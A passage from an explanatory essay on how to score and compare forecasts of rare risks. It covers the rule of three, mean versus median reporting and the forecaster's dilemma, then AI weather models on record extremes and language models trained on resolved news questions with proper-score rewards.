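Pairing cuts the number of questions needed by a factor of about 20,000 for the log score and more than 20 million for the Brier score. It also removes most of the difference between the two scores. Only about 810 of the 81,000 questions have a true risk below 1%, and a tester who asked only those would learn just as much.

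On those 810 questions G says 1% every time, which implies about eight events, but on average only four happen. With the log score, the corresponding figures are about 1,080 questions and five events. The normal approximation behind these question counts is rough with so few events. Treating the events as a Poisson process, the usual model for rare independent events, puts F's chance of being ahead at about 93% for either score, slightly short of the intended 95%. F can also be ahead without its lead being statistically significant. By the normal approximation, a 95% chance of a lead that is significant at the 5% level takes four times as many questions, with 16 to 22 events among them, depending on the score.

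Narayanan and Kapoor's version is plausible, because forecasters on public websites choose their own questions. But a developer comparing two AI advisors can put the same questions to both. The training procedure of Turtel and colleagues has the same advantage, because it compares eight answers to the same question.

### Evidence arrives only when something happens

If G's floor were 0.1% instead of 1%, the paired comparison would take 8.1 million questions under the Brier score, a hundred times as many. The expected number of events would still be four. Pairing removes the irrelevant noise but doesn't change how often the events happen.

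Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, proves a similar result for forecasts of extreme values, such as a range meant to contain 99% of outcomes. When the outcome falls inside both forecasters' ranges, the difference between their scores equals the difference between the ranges' widths, which is known beforehand. Only a miss, an outcome outside at least one of the ranges, adds evidence about which forecaster is better. As misses become rarer, a comparison needs proportionally more rounds but roughly the same number of misses. In one set of simulations, a cautious test that needs no assumptions about the outcomes typically took between 126 and 237 misses to find the better forecaster, whether the correct range was meant to miss 20% of outcomes or 0.5%.

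Even 10,000 outcomes can be too few to show that a forecast triples a small risk. Serafini and colleagues considered two hypothetical earthquake models forecasting the same 10,000 places, one giving each place a 0.1% risk and the other a third of that. They preferred a model only if a confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero. If the lower figure was right, the comparison had an 85% chance of being inconclusive under both the Brier and log scores. If the higher figure was right, the chance was 79% under the Brier score and 70% under the log score. The comparison almost never favored the wrong model, but it was usually inconclusive because the models predict only about ten and three events.

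Less careful methods do produce a winner, and it tends to be the forecaster who states less risk. Suppose the true risk is 1% on each of 100 questions, and one forecaster honestly says 1% while a rival always says 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the rival scores better on every question. Coelho found the same problem in the Diebold–Mariano test, a standard way of checking whether one forecaster's average score is significantly better. In simulations with two equally good forecasters, the test should have wrongly favored each of them 2.5% of the time. With 250 rounds and ranges meant to miss 1% of outcomes, it favored the narrower ranges in 12% to 19% of samples, depending on how the outcomes were distributed, and the wider ranges in no more than 2.8%.

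Two common small-sample corrections barely helped. A bootstrap version, which calculates its own critical values by repeatedly resampling the rounds, removed most of the error. Coelho advises against using the usual critical values when a test is likely to contain few misses. In every simulation with fewer than 25 expected misses, the error in favor of the narrower range was more than twice what it should have been.

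Stock-market data show a similar pattern. Coelho compared six risk models on seven stock indices in windows of 250 days, the length that bank regulators use. When the test significantly favored the model with the lower risk estimate, the remaining days contradicted that result 18.4% of the time, against 6.9% when it favored the more cautious model. In simulations, *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (Bauer, 2025) found that overcautious forecasts were much easier to detect than forecasts that understated the risk. These results concern the size of losses, not yes-or-no events, so the percentages don't carry over to warnings of disaster. But they still suggest that a short, quiet record is more likely to make a forecaster who understates risk look good than one who exaggerates it.

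### What a quiet record can rule out

A record with no events can still show that a stated risk is too high. If the risk is p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for a small p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, credit it to papers from 1981 and 1983 and describe it as very accurate when n is large. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can say with 95% confidence that its risk is at most 3%.

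By the same rule, 3,000 trials without the event put an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the risk, and it takes three million to put the limit at 1 in a million. The trials also have to be independent and comparable. Three thousand dams watched for one dry year don't qualify, because the same lack of rain protected them all.

The rule gives a different answer for the case Narayanan and Kapoor started from, in which a forecaster says 1% when the true risk is 1 in a million. A run of 300 such forecasts with no event has only a 5% chance if the risk is 1%, but is nearly certain if the risk is 1 in a million. Such a run therefore favors the lower figure by about 20 to 1, after 300 questions rather than a hundred million. Exaggeration looks harder to catch in the thought experiment because G exaggerates so little. On the questions that G rounds up to 1%, the true risk averages 0.5%, and it is below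 1 in a million on only one in 10,000 of them.

A few hundred comparable cases are therefore enough to detect a large exaggeration. Human extinction has no such cases, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately. This argument is much stronger than the one about scores, and it applies equally to a forecaster who puts the risk at 1 in a million.

### Does the log score reward shading upward?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the log score encourages exaggeration, because it gives an infinite penalty for ruling out an event that then happens and only a small one for overstating a risk that doesn't materialize. They say a forecaster with a range of estimates would therefore rationally report the higher end.

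Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk of a dam failure is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. Call the unknown risk q and the stated risk x. The expected log penalty, −q ln x − (1 − q) ln(1 − x), is linear in q, so averaging it over the three possibilities gives the same result as substituting the average of q. The best report is therefore the mean of the forecaster's beliefs, 0.37%. Reporting the median, 0.1%, adds 0.002144 points to the expected penalty, and reporting the top of the range, 1%, is worse, adding 0.002641.

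Like the log score, the Brier score and every other proper score make the mean the best report. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in a footnote, but object that a person's "true belief" may be closer to the median. Incentives outside the score can also change which report is best. Forecasters have a reason to raise their reported probability if one terrible score would end their careers, or to lower it if they want to top a ranking before any disaster happens.

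The gap between mean and median can be very large. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) discuss the chance that the argument in a safety report on a particle physics experiment is wrong. In one of their calculations, there is a 90% chance that the report's figure of 1 in a billion is correct and a 10% chance that the correct figure is 1 in a million. The mean is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the median.

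Reporting the mean is calibrated, not alarmist. Suppose 3,000 dams look alike, with 1,000 at each of the three risk levels in the example above. About 11 will fail in a year, or 0.37%, which is the mean risk. An advisor that reports the median predicts three failures and understates the risk by a factor of nearly four.

Nuclear engineers have argued over whether to use the mean or the median when they estimate how often strong earthquake shaking will hit a power plant. The estimates come from many models, each with a weight. *Valorization of probabilistic seismic hazard results in Finland* (Mäntyniemi, Malm and colleagues, 2023) reviews the debate. Abrahamson and Bommer objected to the mean in 2005 because it is unstable for very rare shaking, where a few extreme models can pull it above 84% of the estimates. They also saw the weights as degrees of confidence in the models, not as probabilities.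 McGuire and colleagues replied that analysts who find a model implausible should remove it or give it less weight, rather than keep it and choose a statistic that ignores it.

The mean was the most common choice among the nine countries whose practices Mäntyniemi and colleagues list, while Finland used the median. At three Finnish sites, the mean frequency of ground shaking above a tenth of gravity was 37% to 76% higher than the median. For some slower kinds of shaking, the mean was almost 13 times the median.

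McGuire and colleagues have the better argument, but their approach makes the result depend heavily on the weights given to each scenario. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026), in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, describe two American studies of nuclear plants that had similar medians, but one allowed for much more uncertainty and so had a significantly higher mean. An advisor could exaggerate a risk in the same way, by giving a frightening scenario more weight than the evidence supports and then correctly reporting the mean.

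Cornell, who compared the two American studies in 1992, suggested multiplying a doubtful study's median by the ratio of mean to median found in better-founded ones. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas have since compared thirty assessments to show typical levels of uncertainty, though they warn that analysts may anchor on earlier studies. Ord and colleagues suggest testing a risk model on smaller and more common disasters, where people can check its predictions. If the scenario in which a dam's risk is 1% also implies frequent leaks, engineers can count the leaks and give the scenario less weight if there are too few.

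## Weather models trained to predict extremes

Forecasters who understate a rare risk tend to score well over a short period in which the event doesn't happen. Reviewing forecasts only after a disaster favors those who overstate the risk, because people then look for whoever predicted it. After the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila killed 309 people, Italy put six scientists and a government official on trial for failing to warn the public. In 2012 a court sentenced all seven to six years in prison. An appeals court later acquitted the scientists and cut the official's sentence to two years, and the Supreme Court upheld both decisions in 2015.

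*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the trial as an example of a wider problem. If people judge forecasts only when a catastrophe has happened, forecasters look best by always predicting one, even though this makes their forecasts less accurate overall.

### Why grading only the disasters rewards alarmism

Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared forecasters who gave a single expected value for each one. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information. Another, the "extremist", had the same information but added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. Over all the outcomes, the extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the first forecaster. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. The reversal disappears when outcomes are easy to predict, so the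 problem is worst for events that are hard to predict, such as earthquakes and recessions.

The same thing happens with probabilities if a grader gives disasters extra weight. Suppose an event has probability p, and the grader multiplies the Brier score by w whenever the event happens. A forecaster who states x expects a penalty of

$$wp(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2, \qquad\text{which is smallest when}\qquad \frac{x}{1-x} = w\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

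The best-scoring report therefore multiplies the honest odds by w, the weight given to disasters. If the true risk is 1% and disasters count a hundredfold, the best report is about 50%. Grading only the disasters gives every other outcome zero weight, so the best report is then 100%. The log score leads to the same formula. Training an advisor on data that overrepresents disasters a hundredfold inflates its odds in the same way, though anyone who knows the factor can divide the odds by it to correct them.

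Lerch and colleagues found the effect in real forecasts too. They compared four statistical models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. A model whose volatility could change over time did best over all quarters. But when they scored only the worst tenth or so of quarters, those with very low growth or high inflation, a simpler model with fixed volatility beat it on every measure. The simpler model generally gave wider ranges, which helps when only extreme quarters count. The restricted scores also made all four models look better at forecasting inflation four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, which makes no sense.

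### A score that stresses extremes and stays proper

The remedy is to grade every case but concentrate on the part of each forecast that concerns extremes. This requires a score for a whole distribution, such as a forecast of tomorrow's highest temperature that gives a probability for every possible value. Write F(z) for the stated probability that the temperature will be at most z, and y for the temperature that occurs. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

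$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz,$$

where the second term in the brackets is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. At each temperature z, the expression under the integral is the Brier score for the yes-or-no question of whether the day will stay at or below z. The CRPS adds these scores up over all values of z. Lower is better, and the result is in degrees. The score works for any forecast of a quantity, including a language model's forecast of next month's flu cases.

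In 2011, Gneiting and Ranjan proposed a threshold-weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score, which multiplies the expression under the integral by a weight w(z). To emphasize heat, a grader can set the weight to 1 above 35°C and 0 below. The score stays proper because it is still a weighted sum of Brier scores, and the weights don't depend on the observed temperature. Even on a mild day, it penalizes a forecaster who gave a high chance of 40°C.

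In the simulation, this was enough to put the extremist back in last place. The third forecaster in the table uses only the long-run distribution of outcomes.

| | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% only | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good forecaster | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The weighted score has its own weakness when the threshold r is higher than every value in the record. The penalty on each day is then the integral of (1 − F(z))² above r, and a forecaster can reduce it to zero by assigning zero probability to values above r. Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 outcomes from a distribution with frequent extremes. As they raised the threshold, tests based on the weighted scores increasingly favored a forecast that understated the extremes over a more accurate one. They also found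 that weighted scores were generally no better than the ordinary log score at identifying the better forecaster.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that limits how forecasts can be graded. For properties such as how quickly a forecast's probabilities shrink as events get larger, there is often no score that rewards the right answer.

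Because the CRPS adds up Brier scores across thresholds, it is as insensitive as they are to errors about very rare events. Suppose the chance that a river's highest flood of the year exceeds z metres is e^(−z). A forecaster puts 99% weight on this curve and 1% on a curve with far more extremes, 1/(1 + z)². The forecaster puts the chance of a 20-metre flood at 1 in 44,000, when it is really 1 in 485 million. The extra CRPS, which is the integral of the squared difference between the stated and true distributions, raises the average score only from 0.5 to 0.5000026. Counting only thresholds above 10 metres raises the difference to about 0.06% of the score, which would still take an enormous record to detect.

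### Tail calibration

Because scores can hide errors about extremes, it makes sense to check the calibration of extreme forecasts separately. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) showed that a forecaster can pass the usual calibration tests and still be unreliable about extremes, and they proposed a stricter standard called tail calibration. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with two conditions for a chosen threshold t.

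The first condition is that outcomes above the threshold t happen as often as the forecasts imply. A tester checks this by dividing the number of such outcomes by the sum, over all forecasts, of the probability given to exceeding t. A ratio above 1 means the forecaster understated the risk, and a ratio below 1 means they overstated it.

The second condition concerns how extreme those outcomes are. For each outcome y above t, the tester calculates

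$$\frac{F(y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)},$$

which is the outcome's position within the part of the forecast that lies above t. If a forecaster gives a 5% chance of wind above 12.5 metres per second and a 1% chance of wind above 15, and the wind reaches 15, its position is 0.8. Over many windy days, these positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are close to 1, the forecaster understates how bad the extremes get.

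Like ordinary calibration, tail calibration says nothing about discrimination, so it has to accompany a score, not replace it.

### Training for the tail

If a model could represent the true distribution and had unlimited data, training it with any strictly proper score would lead to the same forecasts. Real models and data are limited, so the choice of score determines which errors remain. Wessel and colleagues tested what happens when training puts more emphasis on extremes. Their models converted the UK Met Office's three-day-ahead wind forecasts for 124 weather stations into probabilities. They trained the models on 21 months of data and tested them on the next 15. They counted wind above 12.5 metres per second as extreme, roughly the windiest 2.5% of the record.

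They used three kinds of model: a simple linear one, a neural network that outputs the two parameters of a bell-shaped curve cut off at zero, and a generative network that produces samples of possible wind speeds. They first trained each with the CRPS alone. Then they added either the threshold-weighted CRPS or a penalty for poor tail calibration, each multiplied by five. The table compares these results with those of the CRPS alone.

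| Model | Addition | Tail calibration error | Overall calibration error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Weighted score | 45% lower | 14% higher | 0.09% worse |
| Linear | Tail penalty | 65% lower | 187% higher | 4.77% worse |
| Neural network | Weighted score | 49% lower | 10% lower | 0.11% worse |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | 2% lower | 16% higher | 0.12% worse |
| Generative network | Weighted score | 49% lower | 1% lower | 0.15% worse |
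| Generative network | Tail penalty | 57% lower | 42% higher | 0.98% worse |

The weighted score looks like the better choice. It nearly halved the tail error in all three models and made forecasts of ordinary weather only slightly worse. The penalty improved the tail less consistently and worsened forecasts outside it more. The 187% increase in the linear model's overall calibration error is so large because that error was small to begin with. In absolute terms, the tail improved by more than the rest worsened.

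Wessel and colleagues also trained the neural network 100 times with the CRPS alone, changing only the random elements of training. The 100 networks had almost the same CRPS and were all well calibrated overall, but for strong winds some were reasonably calibrated and others badly miscalibrated. Choosing a network by its average CRPS would therefore leave its calibration for strong winds more or less to chance. Both additions made this calibration much more consistent across networks, though they slightly worsened it in some that were already good.

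Another variant applied the penalty only to the second condition, the severity of the extremes that happened. This made the positions more even but severely worsened every other measure. The penalty no longer trained the model to get the frequency of extremes right, which is close to the forecaster's dilemma again.

### AI models and broken records

Wind above 12.5 metres per second is fairly common. Weather beyond anything in a model's training data is a harder test, and two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about how well AI models predict it.

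Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, counted every time in 2020 that a place on land broke its 1979–2017 record for the month, and found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, a single high-resolution run of the physics-based model at the European weather centre, ECMWF. The AI models mostly had smaller errors over the whole year, but HRES had smaller errors on the records at nearly all forecast ranges. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit.

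Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that selecting cases by what happened risks the forecaster's dilemma, so they ran other tests. HRES also did better than GraphCast when both forecast a record, and it gave fewer false alarms when the two caught the same share of records.

Zhang then joined Biegert and others in a study of how much the choice of score matters. They compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a newer AI model, Aurora, on forecasts for 2022. HRES again won when they graded only the records that occurred. At longer ranges it came last under a threshold-weighted squared error, which also counts false alarms. Their error rates for heat records give these figures for every 100 records that occurred:

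| | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

Biegert and colleagues found that all the models carried roughly the same information about extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. Most of the difference between the models came from how readily each one predicted a record, much like the moved threshold in tornado warnings. Both scores are biased on this point, since the first ignores false alarms and the second can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. By the cost-loss rule, someone who acts whenever a record is forecast would be better off with HRES than with Aurora if the precaution costs less than about 23% of the loss it prevents. Most users worried about a deadly heatwave would therefore want HRES if these were the only forecasts available.

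The AI models in both studies predict a single value, which is rarely extreme because of how they are trained. Developers typically train them to minimise the squared error, so the best prediction is the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 90% chance of 30°C and a 10% chance of 40°C, the best prediction is 31°C. The model may have learned that 40°C is possible, but a single value can't show that risk.

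A fairer test uses models that give probabilities. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's ensemble, a set of 50 physics-based runs with slightly different starting points. It also includes a version of the ensemble with a standard statistical correction. The table shows the results for record heat in 2022. The first two columns are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last covers forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead.

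| | Brier score compared with the raw ensemble | Records observed per record forecast | Records hotter than every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Corrected ensemble | 14% better | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% better | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% better | 0.97 | 9–17% |

The raw ensemble underpredicted records, and the correction made it overpredict them, forecasting 39% more than occurred. Counting only missed records would hide this overprediction, because the corrected ensemble did as well as the AI models on that measure. The two AI models were close to calibrated and had the best Brier scores. During the heatwave of July 2022, the temperature in London exceeded the forecasts from all 50 runs of the raw ensemble made 12 hours earlier, while the AI models gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the one observed.

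The size of the AI models' advantage depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Researchers usually use one of two reconstructions of past weather. For 2022 these contain 795,818 and 622,799 record-breaking heat cases, but only 317,268 appear in both. The figures above use the first, which comes from the forecasting system that the AI models started from. Against the second, the AI models had a worse Brier score for records than the raw ensemble at three days, but a better one at three and a half. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. The AI models again did better than the raw ensemble, by 7% to 10% at three days and 16% to 19% at three and a half. This is good evidence that they are better at forecasting record heat, though it covers only one year. Rarer hazards such as cyclones may not provide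 enough cases for a similar test.

### Learning from other regions

A heat record in London may be an ordinary summer day in Madrid, so an event that is new to one place can resemble events elsewhere in a model's training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied a clear example in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*. In April 2024 a storm dropped 60 millimetres of rain on the area around Dubai in 12 hours. The highest total for that area in the training data was 33 millimetres. Five days ahead, GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 millimetres. Fuxi got the timing right but forecast less than 33 millimetres.

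GraphCast could have extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai, or it could have learned from equally strong storms elsewhere, which Sun and colleagues call translocation. They found many similar storms with at least as much rain elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. They also traced which inputs affected the Dubai forecast, and some came from as far away as the Atlantic and the Pacific. These findings fit translocation but don't prove it, because Sun and colleagues did not retrain GraphCast without the other storms, which would have been very expensive.

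They had already run this test on tropical cyclones with a smaller model, FourCastNet. When they removed all category 3 to 5 cyclones from the training data, the model could not forecast a category 5 storm. When they removed those cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast strong storms there, though Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues report elsewhere that it did so less well than a model trained on the full data.

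GraphCast also poorly forecast storms that were extreme by the standards of the whole hemisphere, such as one that brought 90 millimetres of rain to Florida in December 2023. Forecasting local records well is therefore weak evidence that a model can forecast something that has never happened anywhere. The cyclone experiment offers a better test, which is to remove the worst events from all the training data and see whether the model still gives them a realistic probability.

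## Language models rewarded on resolved news questions

Developers now train language models on questions with known answers, made from news reports, and reward them for accurate probabilities. News reports cover thousands of events such as ceasefires, bank failures and election upsets, which lack the decades of consistent measurements that weather models learn from. AI forecasters have meanwhile caught up with some of the best human forecasters on everyday questions. It is much less clear whether this training helps a model tell a risk of 1 in 100 from a risk of 1 in 10,000, and one common version of it pushes the model's estimates of both toward zero.

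### How the training works

One question Turtel and colleagues used was whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire before 1 March 2026. The developer sets a cutoff date, here 3 December 2025, and gives the model summaries of ten news articles published by then, along with exact rules for what counts as a ceasefire. The model writes eight answers, which differ because a language model generates words partly at random. A separate system, without access to the forecasts, uses later articles to determine whether the event happened, and training reinforces the answers that scored above the group's average.

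Suppose the eight forecasts are 2%, 4%, 4%, 5%, 5%, 6%, 6% and 8%, and the reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed, so that higher is better. If the event doesn't happen, the 2% forecast earns 0.0024 more than the average and the 8% forecast earns 0.0036 less. If the event does happen, the 2% forecast earns 0.0576 less than the average and the 8% forecast earns 0.0564 more. An event therefore moves the model around 20 times as far as a non-event. If the true risk is 5%, there are 19 non-events for every event, so the upward and downward pushes balance and the 5% forecasts earn the highest average reward.

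The events must be newer than the model, or its training data might already include the outcomes. Repeating questions causes a similar problem, because a model trained on the same question again learns its outcome. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, therefore trained their model on each question only once, in chronological order.

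The reward also reinforces the reasoning behind a forecast, whether or not it was sound. If a dam holds, a model that forecast a 0.1% chance of failure because it misread the inspection report gets a higher reward than one that read the report correctly and forecast 1%. Xu and colleagues warn that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalize whatever happened. Where similar cases recur often enough, developers can avoid this by scoring forecasts against the measured frequency of the event.

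### From the first results to parity with people

In 2025 Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters, small for the time. They used 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, and later added 100,000 that a language model had generated. On 1,265 newer questions, their best system combined seven forecasts and had a Brier score of 0.190. The untrained model scored 0.215 and OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202. Polymarket's prices were much more accurate, at 0.151.

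Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, let the model do its own research. Their agent searches a news archive that stops at the forecast date, reads articles, runs calculations and then states its probabilities. It repeats this on several dates before the event resolves. After training on 1,028 Polymarket events, its Brier score on new events fell from 0.731 to 0.626. (These questions can have many possible answers, and the score adds up the squared errors for all of them, so it runs from 0 to 2.)

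The trained and untrained models each made forecasts from the same sets of articles, as a test of where the improvement came from. The trained model's score was better by about 0.06. Replacing the untrained model's articles with those the trained model had found improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016, depending on which model made the forecasts. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities rather than from finding better evidence.

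Forecasting each event on several dates also makes more use of scarce outcomes. The 1,028 events gave 3,965 dated forecasts, and a version trained on one date per event scored worse, at 0.668. But adding dates can't make up for a shortage of disasters, because fifty forecasts about one dam still share a single outcome.

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on the kinds of questions used in forecasting contests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench combines questions from prediction markets with questions generated from databases, on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices. The comparison found no significant difference between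 the superforecasters and a system from Cassi AI (p = 0.41) or two from xAI (p = 0.16 and 0.15).

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all come from one round in 2024, so the AI systems were competing with an old snapshot. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the weakness is real, and the institute planned a new human round for the fall of 2026. Contests on the forecasting website Metaculus don't have this problem, because people and AI systems answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). A year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points. In August an AI system was leading the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and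 machines (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*), and AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems had taken the top two places.

Some of this skill comes from market prices. Forecasters receive the current market price on ForecastBench's market questions, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no person or AI system had clearly beaten that price by August 2026. An advisor asked about a particular dam usually has no market price to start from. Results on everyday questions also may not carry over to extreme events, since stronger models have sometimes done worse than weaker ones on epidemics and price bubbles.

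### Five proper scores as rewards

In theory, every proper score rewards honest probabilities. Turtel and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of score still matters in practice. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, five times, changing only the reward. The 7,076 training questions and 965 test questions came from news between July 2024 and January 2026, and each concerned an event 7 to 90 days ahead.

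Three of the rewards were new variations: the spherical score, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8). The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the length of the vector whose coordinates are the forecast's two probabilities. Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8) belong to the family of Buja and colleagues, with the two numbers as α and β. Beta(2,8) is meant to stress low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) stresses those near one half.

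The table gives the results on the test questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, with forecasts sorted into ten bins. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen event received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event, so guessing would give 0.5. The last column, calculated separately, shows how much of each reward's weight lies on thresholds below 1%.

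| Reward | Brier score | Log penalty | Calibration error | Discrimination | Weight below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 17% |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1% |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 0.5% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 0.34% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | almost 0 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | – |

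All five rewards significantly improved the Brier score. For comparison, a forecaster who gave every test question the base rate of 28.5% would score 0.204. The models trained with the log score and the Brier score performed almost equally well, and each did best on the score it was trained with.

Those small differences could be luck, since the main comparison trained only one model per reward. Turtel and colleagues therefore repeated the log and Brier conditions with three random seeds, which control the chance elements of training. This time the log reward gave the slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662, and discrimination was identical. Individual runs with the same reward differed by more than the two averages did. The log-trained models were still better calibrated, with an average error of 0.043 against 0.066, although one of the three was no better than the Brier-trained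 ones. Nobody has repeated the other three conditions, so their ranking is much less certain.

Models with similar scores can make different kinds of errors. Turtel and colleagues examined this with a method by Satopää and colleagues that divides an improvement in the Brier score into three parts. Bias is a consistent tendency to state probabilities that are too high or too low. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome, such as giving 5% for a question on one attempt and 15% on the next. Information is how closely the forecasts follow what happens. The table shows how much each part contributed to the improvement over the untrained model, as a percentage of that model's Brier score. A negative number means the model got worse in that respect.

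| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

The Brier-trained model extracted more information, while the log-trained model was steadier. The runs with three seeds showed the same contrast. A user who acts on a single forecast has reason to prefer the log-trained model, but one who combines several forecasts from the Brier-trained model could remove much of the noise and keep the extra information. When Turtel and colleagues took the median of five forecasts, the Brier-trained model improved from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained model from 0.1653 to 0.1627.

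Reduced bias accounts for more than half of the improvement under every reward. The trained models also gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, so much of what they learned may simply be that most events in such questions don't happen. This lesson would not transfer well to questions with a different base rate. A correction applied after training may also reduce this kind of bias with fewer resources. Xu and colleagues describe a separate calibration model that did better than a model trained specifically to forecast, but they note that nobody has compared the two approaches with equal data and computing power.

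### Too few rare events to learn from

In the training questions, 27% of the events happened. That rate is reasonable for a general forecaster, but it provides almost no practice with rare disasters. Training ran for 200 steps of 32 questions each, or 6,400 in all. If each event had had a 0.1% chance of happening, the model would have seen about six happen.

The test was no better suited to small risks. It takes about 810 questions with risks below 1% to distinguish a forecaster who knows each risk exactly from one who rounds them all up to 1%, but the whole test set has only 965 questions. The calibration error is also too coarse. With ten bins of equal width, every forecast from 0 to 10% falls into the same bin, so an advisor could confuse risks of 0.1% and 5% without changing the calibration error much.

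Beta(2,8) doesn't fill this gap, even though it is meant to stress low probabilities. Its weight at threshold c is 72c(1 − c)⁷, which peaks at 12.5% and falls to zero at c = 0. The share of the weight below a threshold t is

$$1-(1-t)^9-9t(1-t)^8.$$

Beta(2,8) puts 0.34% of its weight below t = 1%, a third of the Brier score's share. It puts 0.0036% below t = 0.1%, about one twenty-eighth of the Brier score's share. Almost three quarters of its weight lies between 5% and 30%. If the true risk is 1% and the model says 0.1%, the error adds a little over a quarter as much loss on average under Beta(2,8) as under a Brier score with the same total weight.

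The log reward puts substantial weight on low thresholds, even after the researchers clipped forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. About 17% of its weight lies between 0.1% and 1%, roughly 50 times the share for Beta(2,8). But the questions included so few rare events that this difference could have had little effect on the results.

How a developer keeps the log reward finite also matters. Turtel and colleagues clip the stated probability at both ends, so a model gains nothing by saying 0 instead of 0.1%. In their experiments with the log score, Ye and colleagues instead applied a minimum of 0.1% only to the probability given to the outcome that happened. They prove that this makes the score improper, because a forecaster who estimates a risk at below 0.1% expects a better score from saying 0 than from reporting its actual estimate.

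The distortion extends somewhat further than the minimum itself. With a minimum of ε and a true risk of p, a forecaster who says 0 expects a reward of p ln ε, since an event earns ln ε and a non-event earns nothing. Honesty earns p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is close to p ln p − p for a small risk. Saying 0 is therefore better when

$$\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon} < 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p < 2.718\,\varepsilon.$$

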